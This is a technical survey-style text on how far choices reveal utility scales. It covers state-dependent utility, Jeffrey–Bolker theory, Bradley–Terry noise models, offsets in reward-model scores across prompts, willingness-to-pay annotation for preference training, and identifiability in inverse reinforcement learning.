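The proposed remedies all collect additional data and need an assumption about those data. The most direct is to ask about hypothetical probabilities. Suppose the husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died imagines that the operation has an even chance of success. He says he would find $200 if she dies as good as $100 if she lives, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. His real bets show that probability times scale is twice as large if she lives. The difference in scale fully explains that ratio, so he must think she is equally likely to live or die.

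The method assumes that the person can set aside his own beliefs without changing what money is worth to him. The result also depends on which questions the observer asks. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a version with one stipulated set of probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this version does not guarantee unique probabilities, because the stipulation is arbitrary, but a system that Karni and Schmeidler designed does. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane let the person compare gambles in different states directly, such as $100 if his wife lives against $200 if she dies. This assumes he has preferences between situations he can never choose between. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use such preferences, which go beyond choices. An economist who defines preferences as choices cannot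 accept such a solution.

Drèze prefers to rely on choices and uses acts that influence which state occurs. His example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The storm may miss him, do minor damage or bring down his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would reduce the risk of losing the mast but wouldn't affect whether the storm hits him.

Suppose a bet would pay him $1,000 after minor damage and $400 if he loses the mast. The observer offers him a choice between two coin tosses:

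- on heads he sails alone with the bet, on tails with a crew and no bet
- on heads he sails with a crew and the bet, on tails alone and with no bet

If he is indifferent, the bet adds as much expected utility when he sails alone as when he takes the crew. Let q and r be his probabilities of losing the mast in a storm, alone and with the crew, and let g₁ and g₂ be what the $1,000 and the $400 are worth to him in their respective states. The chance of a storm cancels out, which leaves

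(1 − q)·g₁ + q·g₂ = (1 − r)·g₁ + r·g₂

This simplifies to (q − r)·(g₂ − g₁) = 0. The crew changes the risk, so q and r differ, and g₁ must equal g₂. The observer has found that the gains are equal in the two states without knowing either probability.

The observer can't learn what money is worth to the sailor if the storm misses him from his choices about a crew alone, because a crew doesn't change the chance of that. Tomorrow's weather forecast does change the probability. If the sailor can also choose strategies that depend on the forecast, and the weather office supplies the probabilities of the possible forecasts, the observer can put all three states on one scale. The crew may cost money or be poor company, but the method assumes that it doesn't change what an extra dollar is worth to him in each state. The method also needs enough actions and forecasts to vary the probabilities of all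 the states independently. Drèze expects that condition to fail in most situations, and no action can influence something that has already happened.

Tsakas's remedy also works for past events. Suppose the paralysed man may be in a drug trial, without knowing it, and his wife knows only that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. The observer offers her bets on which he received, first with payments only if he recovers and then with payments only if he doesn't. Within each of these cases, she presumably values money equally whichever treatment he had, so the bets reveal her probabilities. Say she gives the drug a 60% chance if he recovers and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery, p, must then satisfy

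0.6·p + 0.2·(1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p = 0.75. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.4·0.75/0.5 = 0.6, and this is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. Together with her indifference about the insurance, it implies that a dollar is worth six times as much to her if he recovers.

The calculation fails if she thinks the drug has no effect, because her bets then carry no information about his recovery. It also fails if the drug has side effects that change what money is worth to her. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also look for a setting in which the assumption they need is easy to defend.

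### Plans that cover several situations

Knowing the probabilities of different situations is not enough to compare gains across them. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of being ill next year. If she is well, she can go on holiday or stay at home, and she prefers the holiday. If she is ill, she can have a private nurse or go to an ordinary ward, and she prefers the nurse. Her preferences within each situation leave the multiplier and offset of that situation's utility scale undetermined, so, as with the recipe and the drug doses, they don't show whether the nurse matters more to her than the holiday.

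Her preferences between whole plans do show it. A plan says what she gets in each situation. Suppose she is indifferent between these two:

- a holiday if well, the ward if ill
- home if well, and if ill a 25% chance of the nurse, otherwise the ward

The holiday's advantage over home, multiplied by its probability of 0.8, must equal the nurse's advantage over the ward, multiplied by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The nurse's advantage is therefore 0.8/0.05 = 16 times the holiday's.

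In general, suppose she ranks plans by expected utility, with known positive probabilities p(s) and a utility u(s, x) for outcome x in situation s. Another function v gives the same ranking of plans exactly when

v(s, x) = a·u(s, x) + b(s)

with one positive multiplier a for all situations and a separate offset b(s) for each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove the result for prompts as situations.

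The proof starts from the fact that one can mix plans with known chances, just like ordinary gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument therefore applies to plans, and the expected value of every plan under v must be a times its expected value under u, plus a constant. Now take two plans that differ only in situation s, where one gives x and the other y. When we subtract the value of one from that of the other, everything outside s cancels, and dividing by p(s) leaves

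v(s, x) − v(s, y) = a·[u(s, x) − u(s, y)]

So v(s, x) − a·u(s, x) is the same for every outcome in s, and this difference is the offset b(s). Conversely, changing the offsets adds the same amount to every plan's total, so it can't change the ranking.

If the probabilities are unknown, the theorem applies to the products p(s)·u(s, x), so the multipliers of the utilities themselves are free again. The offsets are free whether or not the probabilities are known, because no plan lets the woman choose whether to be ill. Her choices between plans would be the same whether a year of illness were a nuisance or a calamity.

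To learn the difference in utility level between being ill and being well, an observer needs choices that affect which situation occurs. A person's choice about vaccination would work if she cared about vaccination only because it changes her chance of illness. She could also rank gambles in which chance determines both the situation and the outcome, such as a gamble between being ill with a nurse and being well at home.

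| What the observer knows | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Preferences within each situation | A multiplier and an offset for each situation |
| Preferences between plans, probabilities unknown | A multiplier for each situation, with matching changes in the probabilities, and an offset for each |
| Preferences between plans, probabilities known | One common multiplier and an offset for each situation |
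| Preferences between gambles that also settle the situation | One common multiplier and one common offset |

### Jeffrey and Bolker

All these results separate states from outcomes. One of Savage's own examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends, but Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp, and may drown if she does. How good the swim is therefore depends on her probabilities too. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up the distinction and assigned both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I swim with friends". If A is that proposition and B is "I get cramp", then

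U(A) = P(B given A)·U(A and B) + P(not B given A)·U(A and not B)

*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) interprets a theorem on when preferences have such a representation. Every proposition in the theory divides into more specific ones, so there are no final outcomes. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. One of these, averaging, requires that if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, then she must rank "A or B" between them. Averaging is much weaker than independence, because A and B keep the probabilities she already gives them.

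Impartiality requires a test for equal probability to give the same result whichever third proposition, C, it uses. Suppose she likes A and B equally, but likes C more or less than them. If A is more probable than B, "A or C" is further from C in her ranking than "B or C" is. So she likes "A or C" and "B or C" equally only if A and B are equally probable. Bolker adds in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone would allow rankings that no probabilities and utilities of this kind produce.

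Critics object that the theory confuses evidence with causes. Suppose you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You both get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think she has a 90% chance of acting as you do, being nice has a utility of 0.9·5 = 4.5 and being nasty has a utility of only 0.9·1 + 0.1·7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence hers, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does. Broome accepts that this may count against the theory as a guide to decisions, but he defends it as a theory of value, because learning that you will be nice would be good news.

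Jeffrey's theory doesn't require anyone to imagine that a coin toss decides the weather, but its data determine less. Suppose a farmer thinks a good harvest and a failed one are equally likely, gives them utilities of 1 and −1, and doesn't care how a fair coin lands. The last two columns of the table describe the same preferences.

| Proposition | Probability | Utility | Other probability | Other utility |
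|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harvest is good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The harvest is good or the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| The harvest is good or it fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The harvest fails or the coin lands heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| The harvest fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Probability times utility is the same in both versions of each row, but the two utility scales are not positive affine transformations of each other. On the first scale, a good harvest is as far above 0 as a failed one is below it, while on the second, the failed harvest is three times as far from 0 as the good one. So her preferences don't even determine the ratios between her gains and losses. A standard gamble would determine these ratios, but it would require a coin toss that decides the harvest.

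Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the alternatives. A utility function U can become (a·U + b)/(c·U + d), which mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation, if the probabilities change to match. The formulas are simpler if we follow Broome and give utility 0 to a proposition that is bound to be true:

new utility = a·U/(c·U + 1)

new probability = P·(c·U + 1)

Here a must be positive, and c·U + 1 must be positive for every proposition. The farmer's second scale has a = 1 and c = 0.5. For her, any c between −1 and 1 meets these conditions, so the probability of a good harvest could be any number between 0 and 1. The coin's chance of landing heads stays at one half whatever c is, because heads has a utility of 0.

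If c = 0, the probabilities stay the same and the utility can change only by a positive affine transformation. When utility is unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, since any other value would make c·U + 1 negative for some proposition. Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities because it lets one combine better and better outcomes into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory allows them because it doesn't let one assign outcomes the artificial probabilities that such a gamble needs.

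It is hard to tell whether someone's preferences meet this condition. Having no best and no worst proposition is necessary but not sufficient. A utility function that is unbounded in only one direction always has a bounded equivalent, so unboundedness need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition on preferences, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque".

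## What noisy comparisons reveal

The theorems on gambles and plans assume that a person's preferences never waver. But an annotator who compares the same two answers twice may pick a different one each time, especially if they are about equally good. Her inconsistency can be informative, because if she never erred, her picks would only rank the answers to each prompt. If one answer beats its rival 60% of the time and another beats its rival 95% of the time, one might infer that the second pair is further apart in utility. Developers rely on this inference whenever they treat a reward model's scores as more than a ranking. The inference requires assumptions about how the annotator errs, and these matter most when someone compares scores across prompts.

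### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose two answers to a prompt have utilities u₁ and u₂ for an annotator. Each time she compares them, she misjudges each utility by a random error and picks the answer that seems better. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. These assumptions lead to the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

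If ε₁ is a standard Gumbel error, then e^(−(u₁ + ε₁)) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of e^(u₁) times an hour. A higher perceived utility means a shorter wait, so the annotator picks the answer whose alarm rings first. When two independent alarms run at constant rates, the chance that a given one rings first is its share of the total rate:

P(answer 1 wins) = e^(u₁) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₂)))

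The last expression is the logistic function of the utility difference. It gives answer 1 a 50% chance of winning if the difference is 0, 73% if it is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. The odds of winning are e^(u₁ − u₂), so they multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C equally often, both odds are 3 to 1, and the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% chance.

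The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with normally distributed errors:

P(answer 1 wins) = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the errors for the two answers, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If all the spreads are equal, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry. Telling these predictions apart with any confidence would take nearly 3,000 independent judgments of A against C. The models differ more when the comparisons are one-sided. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C equally often, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone.

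Developers rarely have such data. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two answers, so nobody observes whether an answer wins 73% or 88% of the time. The reward model has to infer that rate from choices between similar answers. If those choices are perfectly consistent, no finite gap fits them best, because a larger gap always makes them more probable.

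### Scores on different prompts

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine that prompt's offset, yet a trained reward model gives every answer a definite score. The offsets must therefore come from something else, probably the network's initial weights and the features it uses to score answers to every prompt.

Developers depend on these offsets when they filter training data by keeping the answers that a reward model scores highest across many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well this works on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset. Each prompt had four answers, which human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the 30% of answers it scored highest had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

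Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the offsets. They subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for twelve reference answers to the same prompt, written by two other language models. This doesn't change the ranking within each prompt, but the selected answers got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because some prompts had better answers than others and the subtraction shifted the selection towards prompts with worse answers. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, so their offsets were informative even though the training objective didn't determine them. In another test, a program checked whether answers followed explicit instructions, and the same subtraction lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points.

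The offsets also varied in ways largely unrelated to quality. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly differed from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts accounted for between a third and two thirds of the variation in the models' scores. A cut-off score chosen on one dataset also may not suit another. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

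Collecting data about the offsets is a more reliable way to set them. If a developer trains a reward model to predict ratings, the squared error for each prompt splits into two parts. One measures errors in the differences between answers, and the other measures the distance between the average score and the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in the second part. Some used the correct average ratings, some used averages shuffled between prompts, and some left this part out. At the larger of two model sizes, training with the correct averages improved the selected answers by 0.11 points over shuffled averages and by 0.12 over no averages. The model trained without averages ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs in the right order against 75.3%, but it selected worse answers overall.

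This remedy assumes that a rating of 3 means the same for a recipe as for a drug dose. The experiment could not test that assumption because it measured success with the same kind of ratings. Fine-tuning a language model on data selected with the reference answers, rather than without them, also made no detectable difference, so the practical benefit of better offsets is still uncertain.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) requires less from annotators, who label answers good, normal or bad. Training then pushes the scores into a separate range for each label. Across four model sizes, this changed average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Benchmarks that only compare answers to the same prompt would show little benefit even if the labels had corrected every offset between prompts.

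Other methods discard the offsets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a study guide, lists subtracting a running average of recent scores as a common fix for reward models. This keeps scores from drifting during training, but it subtracts roughly the same number for every prompt, so the differences between prompts remain. Normalising within a prompt can remove those differences. This means sampling several answers to the prompt, subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by their spread.

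*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses this kind of normalisation to train a model to give answers that don't depend on demographic wording. The method scores each answer under the original prompt and under a version that mentions a different demographic group. The difference between the two scores includes any difference in the prompts' offsets, which would otherwise look like a reason to favour one wording. Normalising the score difference across the sampled answers cancels the offset difference.

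Discarding each prompt's offset does no harm if the assistant cannot influence which prompts it gets. Dividing by the spread removes more information. Suppose two recipes score 1 and 2, and two answers about a drug dose score 101 and 111. After subtracting each pair's mean and dividing by its spread, both pairs become −1 and +1. Choosing the better dose then counts for exactly as much as choosing the better recipe, even though the original gap between the dose answers was ten times as large.

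### Utility and noise

The formula above took the size of the annotator's errors as fixed. With a noise scale s, it becomes

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₂)/s))

When s = 1, a gap of 1 gives 73% wins. The win rate rises to 88% if the gap doubles to 2, or if the gap stays at 1 but the person is half as noisy (s = 0.5). We can't distinguish these two changes by comparing the same two answers, however many times we repeat the comparison.

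If s is the same for every comparison, only the unit of the utility scale remains undetermined, and we can take the annotator's noise as the unit. If her noise differs between prompts, each prompt has its own unit. Suppose she can tell at a glance which of two recipes is better and picks it 88% of the time. An error in a drug dose takes some arithmetic to spot, so she picks the correct dose only 73% of the time. A reward model that assumes constant noise would make the utility gap between the recipes twice as large as the gap between the doses, even though she might well think the dose matters a hundred times more.

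Some models let the noise vary. Liu and colleagues multiply the reward difference by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as expertise or age. A factor of 2 halves the noise, and a negative factor describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Suppose laypeople prefer one answer to another 73% of the time and experts prefer it 88% of the time. If we set the factor for laypeople to 1, the reward gap is 1 and the factor for experts is 2.

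Two assumptions make this possible. All annotators must share one reward function, which Liu and colleagues take to be a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. The formula for the factor must also contain a fixed term that the data cannot change, like the 1 for laypeople. Without it, doubling everyone's factor and halving all the rewards would leave every prediction unchanged. The fixed term is therefore a choice of unit, but the first assumption is an empirical claim and may be false. If experts pick the more accurate answer more often because they care more about accuracy, the method will wrongly treat their stronger preference as less noise in their choices.

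Comparing experts with laypeople works because both groups judge the same answers. When one annotator judges different prompts, no utility gap is known to be the same from one prompt to another, so separating her noise from her utilities requires a further assumption about how the prompts are related.

### From frequencies to sizes

Even with constant noise and unlimited data, the gaps may not measure differences in utility. Suppose three answers have utilities 0, 1 and 2 for one annotator, with Gumbel errors added as before. For a second annotator, the same answers have utilities 1, e and e², or about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the errors multiply the utilities instead of adding to them. Where the first annotator perceives u + ε, the second perceives e^(u + ε). The exponential function preserves order, so if ε is the same for both, they make the same pick every time.

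Comparisons cannot distinguish these two people, although their utilities differ by more than the choice of unit and zero. The step from the middle answer to the best is as large as the step from the worst to the middle for the first person, and 2.7 times as large for the second. A standard gamble would distinguish them, because the first person is indifferent between the middle answer and a 50% chance of the best one (with the worst one otherwise), while the second is indifferent when that chance is 27%. So if the Bradley–Terry formula's assumption that errors are added to utilities is false, the formula can predict every frequency correctly and still give the wrong size for a gap.

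Whitfill and Slocum give a more practical reason for doubt. How reliably people pick the better answer is a poor measure of how much better it is. Almost everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and almost everyone will also prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Since both preferences appear in nearly 100% of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size.

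In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and sampled each choice 20 times. The fitted utilities predicted 92% of the held-out choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with about 50% for random guessing. These choices determine neither a zero nor a unit, since adding a constant to every average utility, or multiplying all the averages and spreads by ten, changes no prediction. *Utility Engineering* nevertheless measures how similar two models' values are by the angle between their lists of utilities, which depends on where the zero lies. Its test with gambles is more informative about the sizes of the gaps between utilities. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came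 closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as it should on an interval scale. The models may also have assumed different starting points, so that one which assumed cancer was already cured would assign little utility to a cure. Half of the samples presented the two options in reverse order, which cancels any bias towards the first option but doesn't test whether rewording the outcomes would change the utilities.

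### Choosing between models

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know how gains on some prompts compare with losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always make this choice correctly from picks alone. They assume a single set of preferences, the developer's, so the difficulty does not come from disagreement among people.

Suppose two models give the same responses to every prompt except two. Model 1 is better on the first of these prompts and model 2 is better on the second. One developer might care more about the first prompt and prefer model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they produce the same data no matter how many comparisons we collect. A training method that uses only these data must choose the same model for both developers, so it chooses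 the wrong model for one of them.

The proof matters only if training involves such trade-offs. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, rankings would be enough to identify that model. As evidence that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the error on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the examples rose. This is consistent with trade-offs, but errors on held-out examples can also rise because the model has learned something that doesn't generalise.

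Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how large the resulting loss can be. They picture a language model as a stock of strategies for answering, which it acquired in its initial training on text. Later training only changes which strategy it applies to which query. Because the model cannot tell all queries apart, it must sometimes use one strategy for several of them. Here is an instance of their simplest example, in which three queries look alike to the model:

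| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best overall, though it is not the best on any one query. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives the best strategy on each query 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. Strategy A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A. If C's utility were 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but A would be the best overall.

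Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every training method that uses only rankings. For any pretrained model and any such method, there is a utility function for which the best achievable model's expected utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the method can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. They report that the result also holds when the comparisons contain Bradley–Terry noise, provided that the scores are linear.

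Their theorem goes further than Whitfill and Slocum's because it quantifies the loss, but it gives the worst-case loss, not the loss in a typical training run. The factor is also a ratio of two expected utilities, so it is meaningful only if the utility function has a meaningful zero.

The strategy C example may describe a real problem. A model that checks its work and backtracks when it finds an error will often look clumsier than one that goes straight to the answer, and on easy questions the checking is wasted. Annotators who compare answers one question at a time may therefore train the model not to check its work, even if checking is the better policy over all questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training for such tasks needs human scores as well as rankings.

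### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collect this kind of information by asking annotators for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If $5 is worth exactly five times as much to an annotator as $1, her sums measure utility differences, and she can compare improvements on unrelated prompts by putting a price on each. They train a model so that its reward differences match the stated sums as closely as possible. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, maximising the average learned reward selects the developer's preferred model. The offsets remain free, as in the theorem about plans, but don't affect this choice.

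Five annotators, some of them undergraduates and others experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on responses from two existing collections of conversations. They reported that naming a sum took only 6% to 10% longer than picking the better response. One annotator valued the difference between a proper answer to a question about common data structures and a spreadsheet error message at 6.34. When two answers both explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal, the difference was valued at 0.13.

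Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the data are inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model, because the sums cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would. This is weak evidence, since the model describes errors in repeated judgments of one pair of answers and implies nothing about how the gaps vary over thousands of different pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could say which model she preferred overall. The annotators also picked the better response to each prompt and said how much the improvement was worth. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the picks with DPO and another on those amounts with a modified version of DPO. Each method counted as correct if it leaned towards the model the annotator preferred, or if she was indifferent.

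| Training data | Correct in all 401 cases | Correct in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated sums | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Picks only | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because cases where the annotator was indifferent count as correct for both methods. The percentages imply that she was indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, agreed with the sums in 32 and agreed with the picks in 4. The sums did clearly better, but the test was favourable to them. The same person supplied the sums and the overall judgment, so she may have judged by roughly adding up the sums. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs, and expanded this one "after seeing promising results".

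In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the annotators, so its scores were the true utilities by definition. Training on the exact score differences produced an assistant with a 50% higher average reward than training on the picks those scores implied. The assistant trained on differences had a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than the one trained on picks had after 14,000. The sizes of the gaps can therefore be very valuable when someone reports them without error.

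The gains from real annotators were smaller. On held-out data, both methods favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with sums and 51.1% with picks. Weighting each case by its stated sum raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on sums did better where the responses differed in substance but worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4, while the model trained on picks won 3.8%. This is what one would expect if the sums direct training towards the improvements that matter most, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error.

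The proof requires utility to be linear in money, which is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones. Suppose an annotator has $200 to spend, and her utility for money is its logarithm. She would pay up to $100 to have a drug dose corrected and up to $1 for a better recipe. Giving up $100 lowers her utility by ln(200/100) ≈ 0.693, and giving up $1 lowers it by ln(200/199) ≈ 0.005. The corrected dose is worth about 138 times as much to her as the better recipe, but she would pay only 100 times as much for it. The error grows with the stakes, and nobody can offer more than they have, so measuring utility by willingness to pay is likely to undervalue the most serious improvements.

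The annotators also never paid the sums they stated. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experiments in economics often find no major difference between stated and paid sums. Exaggerating every sum by the same factor would do no harm, because it would change only the unit. But exaggerating more on some subjects than on others would change the trade-offs that the sums are supposed to measure. For example, someone who wants to seem responsible might double her sums for medical safety but not for recipes.

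Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, citing their theorem that multiplying the reward function by a positive constant changes nothing. The theorem allows one constant for all prompts, but this procedure uses five, one for each annotator. Only one annotator priced each example in the training data, so prompts in different annotators' batches get different multipliers. If one annotator prices medical answers with a spread of $20 and another prices recipes with a spread of $1, then $20 for a corrected dose will count for as much as $1 for a better recipe. Dividing by the spread is harmless on the further assumption that the batches are equally important and the annotators differ only in how freely they spend imaginary money.

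Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as an alternative. An annotator might choose between a better recipe for certain and a 10% chance of a corrected dose. If she is indifferent, the corrected dose is worth ten times as much to her, and the comparison requires no assumption about the value of a dollar. But she would have to weigh small probabilities correctly, which people often fail to do in the standard gamble.

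## What behaviour over time reveals

People reveal a good deal about what they want through everyday behaviour, such as driving to work or playing games. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer someone's reward function from such behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. One is to make a robot imitate an expert, which can work without recovering the expert's real rewards. The other is to learn what a person is trying to achieve. This is harder because the developer needs the person's real rewards, but many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and any inference depends on an assumption about how people turn rewards into behaviour.

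### From rewards to behaviour and back

The standard model has states, actions and transition probabilities. In each state s a person picks an action a, and the transition probabilities determine how likely each next state s′ is. Each step earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory, meaning a whole course of behaviour, is worth the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

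An observer needs a model of how a person's reward function affects her behaviour to infer that function from her policy. The simplest model assumes that she always picks the best action. A softmax model allows for mistakes by assuming that she picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the expected discounted sum of the action's immediate reward and all later rewards, and λ is the noise scale. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

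Suppose a student spends every hour either at home or in the library. At the end of each hour, she is equally likely to stay or walk to the other place, whichever place she is in. Her discount factor is 0.9 and her noise scale is 1. Her behaviour fits a reward function under which she doesn't care where she is, but it also fits infinitely many others.

### Potential shaping

To construct them, give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the rewards with

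R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose home has a potential of 0 and the library has a potential of 10. The trip out gains 0.9·10 − 0 = 9. The trip back loses 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes an hour later, so the round trip nets zero. Staying in the library adds 0.9·10 − 10 = −1 an hour, and staying at home adds 0.

The cancellation is general. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

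[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The intermediate potentials cancel, so after T steps the shaping terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every trajectory that starts in s₀. This offset depends only on the starting state, which she doesn't choose, so it can't affect her choices.

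Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a shaping term to a reward function preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding any other term changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

### What each kind of data leaves open

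Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged, even when the data are unlimited. Besides shaping and a change of unit, they identify one they call S′-redistribution. Suppose the student waits for a bus that comes half the time. She may get a reward of 2 whether or not it comes, or a reward of 102 if it comes and −98 if it doesn't. The average is 2 in both cases, so she behaves the same way.

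| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Softmax behaviour with a known noise scale | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps she can never reach |
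| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The unit, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, more |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The unit, shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps she can never reach |

Optimal behaviour reveals little about rewards. If someone always walks to the library, the reward for doing so could be 1 or 1,000. Softmax behaviour reveals more, because how often she makes a mistake indicates how much worse it is than her best option, and the known noise scale sets the unit. This requires knowing her policy in every state, and watching her trajectories reveals nothing about states she never reaches.

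Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the most. They include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0, so they fix the zero as well as the unit. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact formula for the noise. If people compared fragments without error, their choices would determine only the order of the totals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9 instead, it would be worth −0.5, but the order of the three outcomes would be the same, so error-free comparisons of them could not show which action is better on average.

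Choices between gambles avoid this problem without relying on noise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles over trajectories, so these choices determine the trajectories' totals up to the choice of unit and a constant added to all of them. Shaping adds such a constant when the potential is the same in all starting states.

Whether these limits matter depends on what the reward function is for. If a developer wants the best policy in the environment where the data came from, every kind of data in the table is enough except error-free comparisons of fragments, which are not always enough. Some of the other kinds don't determine the rewards in states the agent can't reach, but those rewards don't affect which policy is best.

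### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that does no harm during training can matter when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states, A, B and C, from best to worst. An agent that has wrongly learned the order A, C, B still behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

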